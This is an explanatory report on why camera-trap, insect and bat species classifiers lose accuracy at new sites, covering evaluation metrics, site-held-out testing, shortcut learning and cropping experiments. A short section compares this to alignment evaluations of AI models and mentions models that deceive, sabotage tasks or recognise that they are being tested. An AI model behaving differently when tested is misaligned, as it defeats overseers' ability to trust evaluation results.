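# When wildlife and insect classifiers fail at new sites, and what this teaches about AI safety tests

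## How automated species identification works and how it is tested

Automated species identification uses software to name the animals in photographs, video or sound recordings. Ecologists use it to process material from unattended cameras and microphones, which they leave in the field to learn which species live in a place, how common they are and when they are active. Most current systems are machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn to assign names from examples that people have labelled. Many score above 90% on new material from the places that supplied their training examples, but much lower on material from elsewhere. This drop is a well-measured case of a wider problem in machine learning, that a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. The same problem affects the safety testing of AI models.

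### Cameras, light traps and recorders

A camera trap is a camera fixed in one place, typically on a tree, that takes pictures when heat or motion sets it off. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes how one set of these pictures is collected in the American Southwest. Each trigger starts a burst of up to five frames, about a second apart. Once a month biologists visit the cameras to change the batteries and memory cards, and experts then sort the pictures by hand. Many pictures show no animal, because wind and warm air rising from the ground also set off the camera, or because the animal has left before the burst ends. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) puts the share of empty pictures at about 70%.

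*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that large projects now collect millions of pictures, which people could need decades to identify. Snapshot Serengeti, a project with cameras in a Tanzanian national park, relied on volunteers until the pictures arrived faster than the volunteers could label them. The project now has about 11 million pictures.

Heat sensors respond to the difference in temperature between an animal and its surroundings, so insects and other cold-blooded animals can pass without triggering the camera (Alsini, 2026, *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of 201 studies). Insect camera traps work differently. *Towards a standardized framework for AI-assisted, image-based monitoring of nocturnal insects* (Roy, Alison and colleagues, 2024) describes a night-time design in which an ultraviolet lamp draws moths to an illuminated white board and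 a small computer controls when a camera photographs the board. Sittinger, Uhler and colleagues (2024, *Insect detect*) built a trap for daytime insects around an artificial flower platform. Labelling these pictures takes rare expertise. There are about 160,000 named moth species, thousands may occur at a single location, and even experts cannot distinguish some of them in photographs.

Acoustic recorders do the same job for animals that are easier to hear than to see. They run unattended for long periods and produce terabytes of audio. *Automated Detection of Gibbon Calls From Passive Acoustic Monitoring Data* describes listening to all of it as prohibitively time-consuming and expensive. Software usually turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment, so the methods used for photographs largely apply to recordings too. In this report, a site is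 a fixed place where a camera, trap or recorder collects data.

### Finding the animal, then naming it

A classifier takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. During training, the software adjusts a very large number of internal values until its answers match the labels that people gave. It can use any feature of the picture that helps to predict the label, whether or not that feature is part of the animal.

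A detector draws a box around each animal in a picture and need not name the species. Many current systems run a detector first and then a classifier. The software sets aside pictures without a confident detection as empty, crops out the contents of each box in the rest, and passes each crop to the classifier, which names the animal. The usual detector for camera traps is MegaDetector, which Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, calls the standard first stage. Beery, Morris and Yang ran an early general detector on 4.8 million pictures from Idaho's wildlife agency. The job took under three days on 16 machines and spared staff from reviewing roughly 80% of the pictures.

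The two steps are separate because finding an animal is easier than naming it, and the skill transfers better. One detector can serve many regions and find species that were not in its training data, while the list of names has to suit the region. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) directly compares the two designs at new locations. Single-step models, which find and name animals at once, missed about a quarter of the animals there, and the two-step pipeline missed far fewer. The paper attributes the difference to the two-step design, since both kinds of model learned their species from the same regional pictures. But the pipeline's detector had also trained on millions of pictures from many other projects, which may explain some of the advantage.

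Insect systems follow the same plan with extra steps. In the workflow Roy and colleagues describe, the software finds each insect, separates moths from everything else that came to the light, identifies the moths, and tracks individuals across pictures.

### Accuracy and the scores that correct it

Researchers test a classifier by running it on labelled photographs it was not trained on and counting how often it gives each species each name. These counts form a grid called a confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 1,000 photographs of three species.

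| True animal | Named "deer" | Named "fox" | Named "marten" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 890 | 10 | 0 | 900 |
| Fox | 10 | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| Marten | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 0 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of pictures the classifier names correctly. Here that is 890 plus 70 out of 1,000, or 96%, and the error is the remaining 4%. The classifier missed every marten, but martens make up only 2% of the pictures, so those mistakes lower accuracy by only two percentage points.

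Recall and precision show the failure because they are calculated for one species at a time. Recall is the share of a species' pictures that the classifier named correctly. Here it is 99% for deer (890 of 900), 88% for foxes (70 of 80) and zero for martens. Precision is the share of pictures given a species' name that really show that species. Of the 95 pictures that the classifier named "fox", 70 showed a fox, a precision of 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls, with each species counting equally, and here it is 62%.

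F1 combines precision and recall for one species:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A species' F1 score equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of times the classifier used the name plus the number of times the species occurred. For foxes that is 140 ÷ (95 + 80), or 0.80. Deer score 0.99 and martens zero. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over species, here 0.60. Unlike balanced accuracy, it also penalizes a classifier for overusing the names of common species, as *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) notes. Some researchers use "macro-F1" for a different formula, which averages precision and recall over all classes before combining them. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that the two can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same results.

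*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a set of benchmarks for machine learning in changing conditions, uses macro-F1 as its main score for camera traps. Macro-F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones, and rare species include the endangered ones that ecologists often most need to monitor.

Detectors need another score because a box can be only roughly in the right place. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) sets out the usual calculation. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a human-drawn box closely enough, commonly when the overlap is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Evaluators then rank the detector's boxes by confidence and work down the list, computing precision and recall at each point. Suppose a test set contains four coyotes, and the detector proposes five boxes, of which the first, second and fourth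 are correct. Precision is 100% until recall reaches one half, and 75% when recall reaches three quarters. The detector never finds the last coyote, so recall goes no higher. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.25 + 0.25 + (0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.69. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision scores for all classes.

### Splitting by picture and splitting by site

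All of these scores depend on where the test pictures come from. The simplest method is a random split, in which researchers shuffle the labelled pictures, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Because the shuffle ignores location, pictures from nearly every camera end up in both sets. A split by site instead assigns all of a camera's pictures to either training or testing, so the test pictures come from places not used in training.

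Koh and colleagues express the difference in symbols. Each site *d* has its own probability distribution *P_d* over pictures and labels, and the training data are a mixture of these distributions with weights *q_d*:

P_train = Σ q_d P_d

A classifier can be tested on new pictures from the sites it was trained on (a same-site test) or on pictures from sites left out of training (a held-out-site test). The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap.

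The right test depends on how the classifier will be used. Suppose a park has forty cameras that will stay in place, and its staff have labelled a tenth of the pictures and want software to label the rest. A same-site test suits them well. If the park plans to put up new cameras or download a classifier someone else trained, its staff can learn little from a same-site score and need a held-out-site test. Both designs are common. Of the studies Alsini reviewed, 61 held out whole sites and another 61 tested only on a random split.

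A random split can give misleading results even for the park with fixed cameras. Frames from one burst are almost identical, and a shuffle will often put one in training and the next in the test, so the classifier gets credit for matching a near-copy. This problem is called leakage. In their 2018 study, Beery and colleagues trained on pictures from even days and ran their same-site test on pictures from odd days. They didn't use a single cut-off date because vegetation and animals change with the seasons, and those changes would have mixed the effect of time with the effect of place. Leakage also occurs when archives overlap. Fergus found that 1,039 of 21,640 candidate test pictures (4.8%) were already in the training archive. He removed every burst that contained an overlapping picture, and also reported results for a stricter set from contributors with no overlapping pictures.

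### What changes from one site to the next

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. For wildlife classifiers, it helps to distinguish four kinds, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Background and lighting have received the most attention. A fixed camera photographs the same trees thousands of times. If most of its pictures show deer, the trees predict the label about as well as the deer do, and the classifier may learn to rely on them. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere is called a shortcut. In an example from the 2018 paper by Beery and colleagues, a commercial image-recognition service identified a cow in a pasture but returned labels such as "water" and "seashore" for cows on a beach. Audio classifiers can learn similar shortcuts because each microphone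 records its own pattern of background noise.

Equipment and its placement vary as well. Some cameras use infrared light at night and others use a white flash, and their angle and distance from the animal differ. *A Scalable Multi-Sensor Vision Framework for Automated Bat Monitoring* cites a bat classifier that stayed above 96% accurate at most new sites but fell as low as 17.8% where the viewing angle or distance was unusual. Insect traps still have no standard hardware, so a model may be used with a different camera and lamp in each new project.

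A change in the mix of species can change a classifier's score even when the classifier stays the same. If the invented classifier above were used at a site with 360 deer, 440 foxes and 200 martens, and its error rates for each species did not change, its accuracy would drop from 96% to 74%. Balanced accuracy would stay at 62%, because recall for each species would be the same. Macro-F1 would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, because precision for a species depends partly on how many other animals could be mistaken for it. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image-analysis software, warns against comparing accuracy between data sets for this reason. The mix can also cause problems during training. Koh and colleagues suspect that differences between cameras make a model more likely to associate particular animals with particular places.

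A new site may also hold species that never appeared in training. A classifier can only assign labels from a fixed list, so it cannot name these species correctly. DeepFaune, a widely used European classifier, has no label for the capercaillie or the curlew, according to Fergus. Even SpeciesNet, a Google model with 2,498 categories, lacked labels for some Australian animals, such as the musky rat-kangaroo, until researchers there trained their own version. Removing the background from images does not help with this problem. Some systems give a broader label, such as the genus or family, when confidence in the species is low. That may be enough for a general survey, but it does not help a ranger who wants an alert for one species.

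### The parallel question for AI models

Developers of AI models face a similar question. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended, for instance whether it deceives people or sabotages the tasks they give it. Testers write or select the prompts and simulated tasks, and developers use the results to judge how the model will behave in deployment, with real users and real tasks. Those users may make different requests, connect different tools and have much longer conversations, so this judgement is like using a classifier's score at one set of sites to predict its performance at another. The comparison is an inference from the similarity between the two problems, and it is imperfect because an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which a wildlife classifier cannot do.

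## Twenty desert cameras: the 2018 study that measured the drop

By 2018, a combination of several networks had reached 94.9% accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti, a large collection of camera-trap pictures from Tanzania. But none of the earlier studies that Beery and colleagues surveyed had reported a result for a location outside the training data, so nobody knew whether such accuracy would hold at new sites. That September, at the European Conference on Computer Vision, Beery and colleagues reported that their classifiers made more than twice as many mistakes at new cameras in the same region as at the cameras they were trained on.

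### One region, two sets of cameras

The pictures came from two US government agencies, the Geological Survey and the National Park Service. The full collection, Caltech Camera Traps, has 243,187 pictures from 140 locations. For this study, the researchers picked 20 locations at random from the American Southwest, which gave them 57,868 pictures. The labels cover 15 classes of animal, plus one for empty frames. Some classes are single species, such as the coyote, and others are broad groups, such as birds. The researchers did not balance or filter the pictures. A few species dominate, and the mix of animals differs from camera to camera.

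Snapshot Serengeti was far larger, but one label there can cover up to ten frames, and the animal may appear in only a few of them. It also lacked boxes showing where the animals were. For the desert pictures, paid online workers drew the boxes, with at least three people working on each picture. They knew which animal to look for from the biologists' labels. The boxes let the researchers test a classifier on the animal alone as well as on the whole scene.

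They then divided the cameras. Nine randomly chosen locations supplied only test pictures, 23,275 in all. One more supplied 1,725 pictures for validation, which here means deciding when to stop training. The other ten locations supplied pictures for both training and the same-site test. Their 15,827 pictures from odd days went into the test. Their pictures from even days were split between training (13,553) and a second validation set (3,484), and no burst contributed to both. The paper calls the locations used in training "cis-locations" and the others "trans-locations", and later studies of these pictures often keep the terms.

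Alternating the days keeps the seasons the same in training and test, but it also makes the same-site test fairly easy. A test picture can come from the same camera one day after a training picture, when the vegetation has barely changed. A classifier trained in spring and used in autumn would probably make more errors at the same cameras than it did in this same-site test.

The researchers kept to one region for a similar reason. The animals and plants are broadly the same across the Southwest, so the held-out sites test whether a classifier can recognise familiar species in unfamiliar scenes. The iWildCam contests later used the same idea with many more cameras.

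### Twice the errors at new cameras

The researchers used Inception-v3, a standard image network of the time, which had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained it on the desert pictures. From each training run they saved two versions, one expected to do best at the training sites and one expected to do best at new sites. They chose the second version using labelled pictures from the held-out validation camera. A park that downloads a finished classifier can't choose a version this way, so its results may be slightly worse than those reported for the held-out sites.

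The table shows the share of pictures or bursts, excluding empty frames, that the classifiers misidentified. The last two columns give the gap between same-site and new-site error in percentage points and as a percentage increase over the same-site error.

| Input | What counts as correct | Same-site error | Held-out-site error | Gap in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Each frame separately | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 115% |
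| Whole picture | Most confident answer in the burst | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.8 | 95% |
| Whole picture | Any frame in the burst | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.8 | 92% |
| Cropped animal | Each frame separately | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 140% |
| Cropped animal | Most confident answer in the burst | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.7 | 123% |
| Cropped animal | Any frame in the burst | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 | 118% |

On whole pictures, accuracy fell from 81% at the training sites to 59% at the new ones. The researchers wondered whether empty frames caused the drop, since a classifier that has to tell an animal from an empty scene might rely more on the scene. They trained one version with empty frames as a sixteenth class and one without. With empty frames, error rose from 20.83% to 41.08%, almost the same as without them, so they explain very little of the drop.

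### Two measures of the same gap

Cropping cut the gap in error rates between familiar and new sites from 22.0 percentage points to 11.4, but the gap grew from 115% to 140% of the error rate at familiar sites.

Out of 10,000 whole pictures, the classifier would get about 1,900 wrong at the old cameras and 4,100 at the new ones, or 2,200 more. With pictures cropped to the animal, it would get about 800 wrong at the old cameras and just under 2,000 at the new ones, or 1,100 more. A project can use the gap in percentage points to work out how many extra mistakes a move will bring, and the relative increase to see how far off the same-site test would be as a forecast. With cropped pictures, staff who planned for 800 mistakes would face 2.4 times as many.

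Someone choosing between the two classifiers for a new site needs only the held-out error, which is 20% with cropping and 41% without. The two measures matter more for working out why cropping helps. If it helped mainly by hiding the scenery, it should remove a larger share of the errors at new sites, where the scenery is misleading, than at the training sites. It removed 52% of the errors at the new sites and 57% at the training sites. Cropping also helps at every site because the network shrinks each input to a small square, and an animal that fills the square keeps more of its detail. We therefore can't conclude from these figures alone that cropping made the classifier less dependent on place, although it did make it more accurate.

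(In discussing its results, the paper gives 92% as the relative increase for cropped animals under the most lenient scoring. Its own table has 118% there, which agrees with the error rates, and 92% for whole pictures.)

### Detectors, and the help that bursts give

Detectors' performance dropped much less at new sites. Beery and colleagues trained two versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, each built on a different network. Measured frame by frame, mean average precision was about 77% for both versions at the training sites, and fell to 70.2% for one and 71.4% for the other at the new sites. Error, defined as the distance from a perfect score, rose by 28% to 30%, compared with 115% for the whole-picture classifier.

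Even that gap nearly closed when the researchers took the most confident box from each burst. One detector then scored 84.8% at the old sites and 84.1% at the new ones, and the other scored 86.2% and 85.4%. Many frames are hard because the light is poor or the animal is moving, distant, camouflaged, partly hidden by a bush or too close to the lens. A second later, the animal may be in plain view. Biologists also flip back and forth between frames when they label pictures. The detectors did better on difficult frames from the old sites than on those from the new ones, but one clear frame in the burst was usually enough to make up the difference.

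The most lenient scoring, which counts a burst as correct if the detector got any frame right, shows how the relative measure can exaggerate. The detectors scored about 95% at the old sites and 92% to 93% at the new ones, a loss of less than three points. Because they made so few errors at the old sites, this small loss raised the error rate by 39% for one detector and 56% for the other. These scores are also unattainable in practice, since only someone who already knows the answer can tell which frame to trust.

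The detectors still needed a lot of work. With the confidence threshold set low enough to find 95% of the animals, only about 1% of the boxes they drew were correct.

Bursts helped the classifiers less. Using the most confident label from each burst shrank the whole-picture gap from 22.0 points to 16.8 and the cropped-animal gap from 11.4 to 8.7. Some wrong labels lasted through the whole burst. In one case, the classifier labeled a bobcat as a cat in all three frames, with an average confidence of 0.82. In another, it labeled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with a confidence of 0.84, and the remaining frames showed only a blurred tail and an empty scene. These are two selected examples, but they suggest that reviewing only the low-confidence labels would not catch every such error.

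### Whether more pictures would have closed it

The researchers plotted each species' error (one minus the area under the precision–recall curve) against its number of training pictures and fitted lines to the points. Based on the lines for cropped animals, a species needs about 500 training pictures to reach a 5.33% error at the training sites and about 10,000 to reach the same error at new ones. This twentyfold difference is rough because the lines fit loosely. On average, the number of pictures accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in error between species.

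Nor does it follow that a project could solve the problem by collecting twenty times as many pictures at the cameras it already has. In the supplement, the researchers trained on a quarter, a half and all of the pictures from each training site. Accuracy on cropped animals at the new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Four times the data bought 2.8 points, nearly all of them from the first doubling. (These accuracies run somewhat higher than the 80.4% implied by the main results, so they are best compared with one another.)

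Beery and colleagues also trained on one, two, three, five and ten locations, and the held-out score changed little beyond two. They still expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten locations, but deliberately kept the number small to study what happens when a classifier has seen only a few places. They repeated the experiment with two other validation cameras and got much the same results.

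They also tried a training method that rewards a network for naming the animal and penalises it for keeping information that would identify the camera. It did no better than ordinary training.

### Other explanations for the gap

Accuracy could have dropped at the new cameras because they photographed more of the species that were already hard to classify. Beery and colleagues found similar overall proportions of species in the two test sets, so they judged that the mix probably did not account for the drop. The plots of error by species support this. For a given number of training pictures, a species tended to have a higher error at the new sites, and a few common animals dominating the average could not produce that pattern.

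Each camera has its own mix of animals, so a classifier can still learn to use the scenery as a shortcut. That would lower its accuracy at new cameras even if the two test sets contained exactly the same proportions of each animal. This drop is part of the effect the study set out to measure.

The nine held-out cameras may simply have taken more difficult pictures. The researchers chose them at random, but with so few cameras, chance could still have made the held-out pictures harder. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) provides a partial check. It tested general-purpose models that had not trained on any of the twenty cameras, using animals cropped from the same pictures. Every site was new to these models, so any difference between their scores on the two test sets had to come from the pictures. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to written descriptions, named 39.1% of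 the animals correctly in the same-site test set and 34.7% in the held-out set. Long-CLIP, a variant for longer descriptions, scored 42.4% and 37.6%, and BioCLIP, which was trained on pictures of many kinds of living things, scored 21.1% and 14.5%.

All three models did worse on the held-out cameras, by four to seven points, so some of the 11.4-point gap for cropped animals may come from harder pictures. It is hard to say how much, because these models got most of the pictures wrong, and a five-point drop from 39% may not be equivalent to one from 92%. A cleaner check would be to train on the nine held-out cameras and test on the other ten. If accuracy also fell on those ten, harder pictures could not be the main cause.

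The design does not separate the effects of scenery and equipment, because the cameras differed in flash and position as well as surroundings. The measured gap is the combined effect of a different place and a different camera, which is what a project faces when it expands within a region. The figures describe a fairly mild change of conditions, since Beery and colleagues left other regions and species new to the classifier for later work.

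### Newer models on the same pictures

Newer networks still lose accuracy at new sites. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, Vyskočil and Picek (2024) trained nine of them on the ten training sites. When given whole pictures, ResNeXt-50 had the highest accuracy of the nine at the training sites (86.8%) and the lowest at new sites (35.8%). EfficientViT-L3 had the highest accuracy at new sites (60.4%) but ranked eighth at the training sites (83.5%).

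Cropping helped here as well. EfficientViT-L3 scored 87.2% on cropped animals from the training sites and 76.9% at the new site, so its gap shrank from 23.1 points to 10.3. The relative increase in error also fell, from 140% to about 80%, whereas in 2018 cropping had raised it. This fits better with the idea that cropping makes a classifier depend less on place. When Vyskočil and Picek also erased the remaining background inside the crop, accuracy at the new site fell for two of the three networks they tried and rose by half a point for the third. They ran these comparisons on the validation pictures, so all of the held-out figures come from a single camera, and the networks might rank differently at another.

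Santamaria and colleagues used all nine held-out cameras, excluding pictures in which a detector found no animal. The best model they trained on the desert pictures was WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to wildlife. It scored 91.7% at the training sites and 84.5% at the new ones, so its error nearly doubled, from 8.3% to 15.5%. In 2018, Inception-v3's error on cropped animals was almost the same at the training sites but 19.6% at the new ones. The two test sets differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that several years of progress brought some improvement at new cameras that would not have shown up in a same-site test.

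A much harsher test is to train a classifier elsewhere and then run it on the desert pictures, as other researchers have done. In *WildIng*, a version of CLIP with a small add-on trained on Snapshot Serengeti scored 84.8% on pictures from there but 16.2% on pictures from the nine held-out desert cameras. Plain CLIP, with no wildlife training, scored 34.7% on the same desert pictures, so the African training more than halved accuracy there. The paper's own method, which adds written descriptions of each animal, scored 90.7% on the Serengeti pictures and 40.0% on the desert ones.

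Alsini lists two more cases. A classifier for a programme managing nilgai, an Asian antelope introduced to south Texas, sorted animals into twenty groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, its score fell from 0.89 in Texas to 0.22 on the Caltech pictures. The other classifier combined a detector with a transformer, a type of network that compares every part of a picture with every other part. Trained on Ohio pictures of 45 species, it scored 85.27% on test pictures from the same collection and 58.24% on the Caltech pictures without further training. That loss of 27 points was the smallest among the six designs compared, and the other five lost between 28.8 and 33.4 points. The 27-point loss is larger than the 22 points that Beery and colleagues measured on whole pictures, but the region, the cameras and the mix of species all changed at once, so we can't tell how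 much each contributed.

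## Cameras in disturbed tropical forest: what happens when the background is removed

The desert cameras in the 2018 study differed in both surroundings and equipment, so either could have lowered accuracy at new sites. A survey in Malaysian Borneo used one camera model everywhere, which rules out differences between models as a cause. In *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2022) used the survey's photos to test whether a classifier trained on one kind of forest would work in another, and whether cropping out the background would help.

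### Five levels of disturbance

The survey ran from 2011 to 2018 at sites ranging from unlogged forest to oil palm plantations. Ecologists had graded the surroundings of individual cameras on a five-step scale: undisturbed forest, disturbed forest, heavily disturbed forest, herbaceous scrub and open ground. Each trigger produced a burst of ten frames. After discarding empty frames, unlabelled pictures and a few other kinds of image, Norman and colleagues were left with about 378,000 pictures from 640 camera deployments.

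The researchers first compared three standard networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and Inceptionv3, on 51 classes of animal. The training set had 76,637 pictures, with no more than 5,000 per class. On new bursts from the same survey, all three networks had accuracies between 72.8% and 73.5% and mean F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.63. The choice of network hardly mattered, and the researchers continued with Inceptionv3, which had the highest F1.

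The choice of training pictures mattered more. Raising the limit to 10,000 pictures per class increased accuracy to 82.8%, but mean F1 rose only to 0.67, because the extra pictures all belonged to the 11 most common classes. Leaving out the rare animals did not help. A network trained on the 21 most common classes named 76% of the common animals correctly, the same as one trained on all 51.

### A new camera cost more than a new habitat

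For the main experiment, the researchers kept 14 classes that occurred at every disturbance level and divided the pictures in two ways. In one, they split the pictures by burst, so the same cameras supplied both training and test pictures. In the other, they held back a tenth of the cameras at each level for testing.

Classifiers trained on a single level had a mean F1 of 0.76 at familiar cameras in a familiar habitat, 0.32 at new cameras in the same kind of habitat, and 0.27 at new cameras in an unfamiliar habitat. Most of the loss came with the change of camera, and the change of habitat added only 0.05. The 0.76 comes from the first version of the data and the other two scores from the second. The two versions seem to be about equally difficult, because the score at new cameras in unfamiliar habitats was 0.30 in the first and 0.27 in the second.

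The same-camera score is probably somewhat too high, because Norman and colleagues kept the images within each burst together, but two bursts of the same pig, taken minutes apart, could still end up on opposite sides of the split.

The background can also change around a camera that stays in place. If loggers clear the surrounding trees, a classifier trained on the old pictures may start to fail, and ecologists could mistake its errors for a change in the wildlife. Norman and colleagues therefore advise against treating a classifier as finished once it is trained.

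### How a fixed camera teaches the scenery

A training label usually applies to the whole picture, so it doesn't show which part is the animal. *Animal Species Recognition with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) warns that a classifier trained on a small data set is more likely to learn the background instead of the animal.

In an invented example of how this happens, a camera by a stream takes 900 pictures of pigs and 100 of deer, while a camera on a ridge takes 100 of pigs and 900 of deer. In 60% of the pictures, the animal is clear enough to identify by its shape. In the other 40%, it is too dark, distant or half hidden for its shape to help.

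A classifier that uses only the animal correctly labels the 60% of pictures that are clear and guesses right on half of the other 40%, so its accuracy is 80%. On the unclear pictures, answering "pig" at the stream and "deer" on the ridge is right nine times out of ten. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, so it moves the network towards this rule, and accuracy rises to 60% plus nine tenths of 40%, or 96%.

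Now the project puts a camera beside another stream, where 900 of the 1,000 pictures show deer. The classifier still gets the 600 clear pictures right. It calls all 400 unclear animals pigs, which is right for only 40, so its accuracy drops to 64%. The classifier that ignored the scenery would still score 80%, but anyone choosing between the two by their same-site scores would have rejected that one.

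The high score does not reveal this, because a better classifier could also reach 96% on the original cameras by recognising the animal in 92% of pictures and guessing at the rest. That classifier would score 96% at the new stream too. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 on the original cameras are also 96% for both classifiers, because the shortcut misclassifies as many pigs on the ridge as deer at the stream.

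The difference appears only when someone breaks down the results by both camera and species. The classifier with the shortcut misidentifies 40 of the 100 deer at the stream and none of the 900 on the ridge. The better one misidentifies about 4% of the deer at each site. A project can run this check on pictures it already has, if they include enough animals at sites where their species is uncommon.

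### What cropping recovered

Norman and colleagues then ran the pictures through MegaDetector, cropped each one to the box with the highest confidence score, and trained the same network again on the crops. The table shows mean F1 at cameras that supplied no training pictures.

| Habitats in training | Habitat in the test | Whole picture | Cropped animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | A different level | 0.27 | 0.62 |
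| Four levels | The remaining level | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| All five levels | The same five levels | 0.47 | 0.77 |

In Alsini's review, the score recovers from 0.27 to 0.73, but two changes contributed to that rise. Cropping alone raised the score from 0.27 to 0.62, and training on four habitats instead of one raised it to 0.73. The total number of training pictures was the same for every combination of habitats, so the second gain came from the variety of habitats, not the number of pictures.

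Cropping enlarges the animal, as in the desert study, so hiding the scenery may not be the only reason it helps. In Borneo, cropping reduced the gap to a perfect F1 score by about half at familiar cameras (from 0.26 to 0.13) and by 57% at new ones (from 0.53 to 0.23). The larger reduction at new cameras suggests that hiding the scenery helps, whereas the desert figures were slight evidence against this. But the difference between the two reductions is small, and the 0.26 comes from classifiers trained on four habitats, while the other three figures come from classifiers trained on all five.

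Stronger evidence comes from the whole pictures, where mean F1 fell from 0.76 at familiar cameras to 0.32 at new ones in the same habitat. Animals should look about as small at both, so lost detail can't easily explain the fall. The classifier must have relied on something particular to each camera. Scenery is the obvious candidate, but each camera also has its own height, angle and usual lighting.

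Cropping also helped outside Borneo. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) reports that it improved macro-F1 by around 25% on a very large collection, with similar gains on two public ones. But cropping depends on MegaDetector finding the animal, and it missed some, mostly those entering or leaving the frame with only a leg or tail in view. The Borneo comparison left those pictures out. Including them, with each missed detection counted as an error, lowered the cropped classifier's accuracy by 5%, but lowered the whole-picture classifier's by only 1% because it could still produce an answer for them.

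### Keeping the animal and changing the background

A cropped box still contains some background, but researchers can go further by cutting the animal out along its outline and pasting it into an empty scene. In *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,585 animals from Snapshot Serengeti. They trained one detector on 500 real pictures per species and another on the same pictures plus 500 pasted ones, then tested both at locations that had supplied no real training pictures of animals. Over ten random choices of locations, the pasted pictures raised mean average precision by 0.0156, a relative gain of about 8%. Most species benefited, but eight did substantially worse, including elephants and hippopotamuses.

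The experiment tests a remedy and gives less evidence about the cause of the drop. A gain of 8% looks small if scenery causes most of the drop, but half of the training pictures still showed animals in their original surroundings, so the detector could keep using the scenery as a shortcut. The gain also has more than one possible source. The second detector had twice as many training pictures, and the empty scenes came from the test locations, so it had already been trained on those backgrounds.

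To test whether a trained classifier uses the background as a shortcut, researchers would show it the same cut-out animal against several backgrounds, without retraining it. If its answer changes from "pig" to "deer" when only the background changes, the background caused the change. They would also need to paste some animals back into empty frames from the cameras that photographed them, to check whether the classifier reacts to the cut edges.

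An attention map is a heat map laid over the picture, showing which areas most influenced the classifier's answer. If it highlights the trees, there is good reason to suspect a shortcut. Alsini cites four studies in which training with pasted animals measurably moved attention from the background to the animal. A map centred on the animal is less conclusive, because it doesn't show what information the classifier used there. The classifier could be relying on the animal's apparent size, which depends on its distance from the camera.

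### Deer and pigs on Guam

Bak, Camp and colleagues (2025), in *Automated methods for processing camera trap video data for distance sampling*, compared two ready-made models on videos from 39 sites at an air force base on Guam, where they wanted to count Philippine deer and pigs. The first model was trained on 250,000 African videos. Its tropical forest backgrounds resembled Guam's, but the animals closest to the targets were duikers (small antelopes) and African wild pigs. The second, called the European model, was trained in Germany on animals that look more like those on Guam, including roe deer and wild boar. If scenery were all that mattered, the first model should do better on Guam.

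The European model found 88% to 96% of the deer and pigs, depending on the species and the direction the camera faced, while the African model found 50% to 84%. The paper also reports accuracies of 78% to 84% for the European model and 39% to 67% for the African one. These are lower than its formulas allow, given its precision and recall, so recall (the share of animals found) is the safer comparison. Bak and colleagues conclude that similar backgrounds appear to matter less than similar animals.

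The European model is the African model with further training on about 13,000 German videos, so it was trained on both kinds of scenery. The result therefore shows that training on the right sort of animal can help a great deal even when the videos show the wrong kind of forest, but not that a model trained only in temperate forest would have done as well. Scenery may also have affected a different kind of error, since the African model was better at recognising empty videos and was usually more reliable when it reported a deer or a pig.

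### Bats photographed from an unusual distance

The classifier in the bat study mentioned earlier failed at one site even though the software had removed the background. For *BatNet* (2023), Krivek, Gillert and colleagues photographed bats at the entrances of the German caves and tunnels where the bats hibernate. Their software draws a box around each bat, erases everything in the box except the bat, and then names the species. The team added the erasing step to stop the classifier from learning the background.

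The classifier correctly labelled 99.3% of new pictures from the 32 training sites. The researchers then tested it at six new sites. At three of them, the camera stood less than three metres from the entrance and at an angle below 45 degrees, as in most of the training pictures, and accuracy was between 96.7% and 98.2%. At two sites with a wider angle, it was 90.8% and 86.3%. At the last site, Calw, the camera stood more than three metres away, and accuracy was 17.8%.

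Most of the failure at Calw came from the detector, which finds bats before the software identifies their species. The detector's F1 there was 0.38, compared with at least 0.95 at the other five sites. When the team retrained only the detector, accuracy at Calw rose above 95%, so the part that identifies species already worked well. However, Calw was the only site with an unusual distance, so something else about the site may have contributed.

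### Tracing a failure to its cause

A team whose classifier fails at a new site can start by scoring the detector and the classifier separately. If the detector is missing animals, as at Calw, adding new backgrounds to the classifier's training set will not help. The team can then compare sites grouped by camera distance and angle to see whether camera placement explains the failures, if each group has enough sites. Cropping shows whether the classifier does better when the animal fills more of the picture and less scenery is visible, but only swapping the background, with the animal and the classifier unchanged, isolates the effect of the scenery. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer in every scene, the animal itself may look unlike anything in the training pictures, as the African model's difficulties on Guam suggest.

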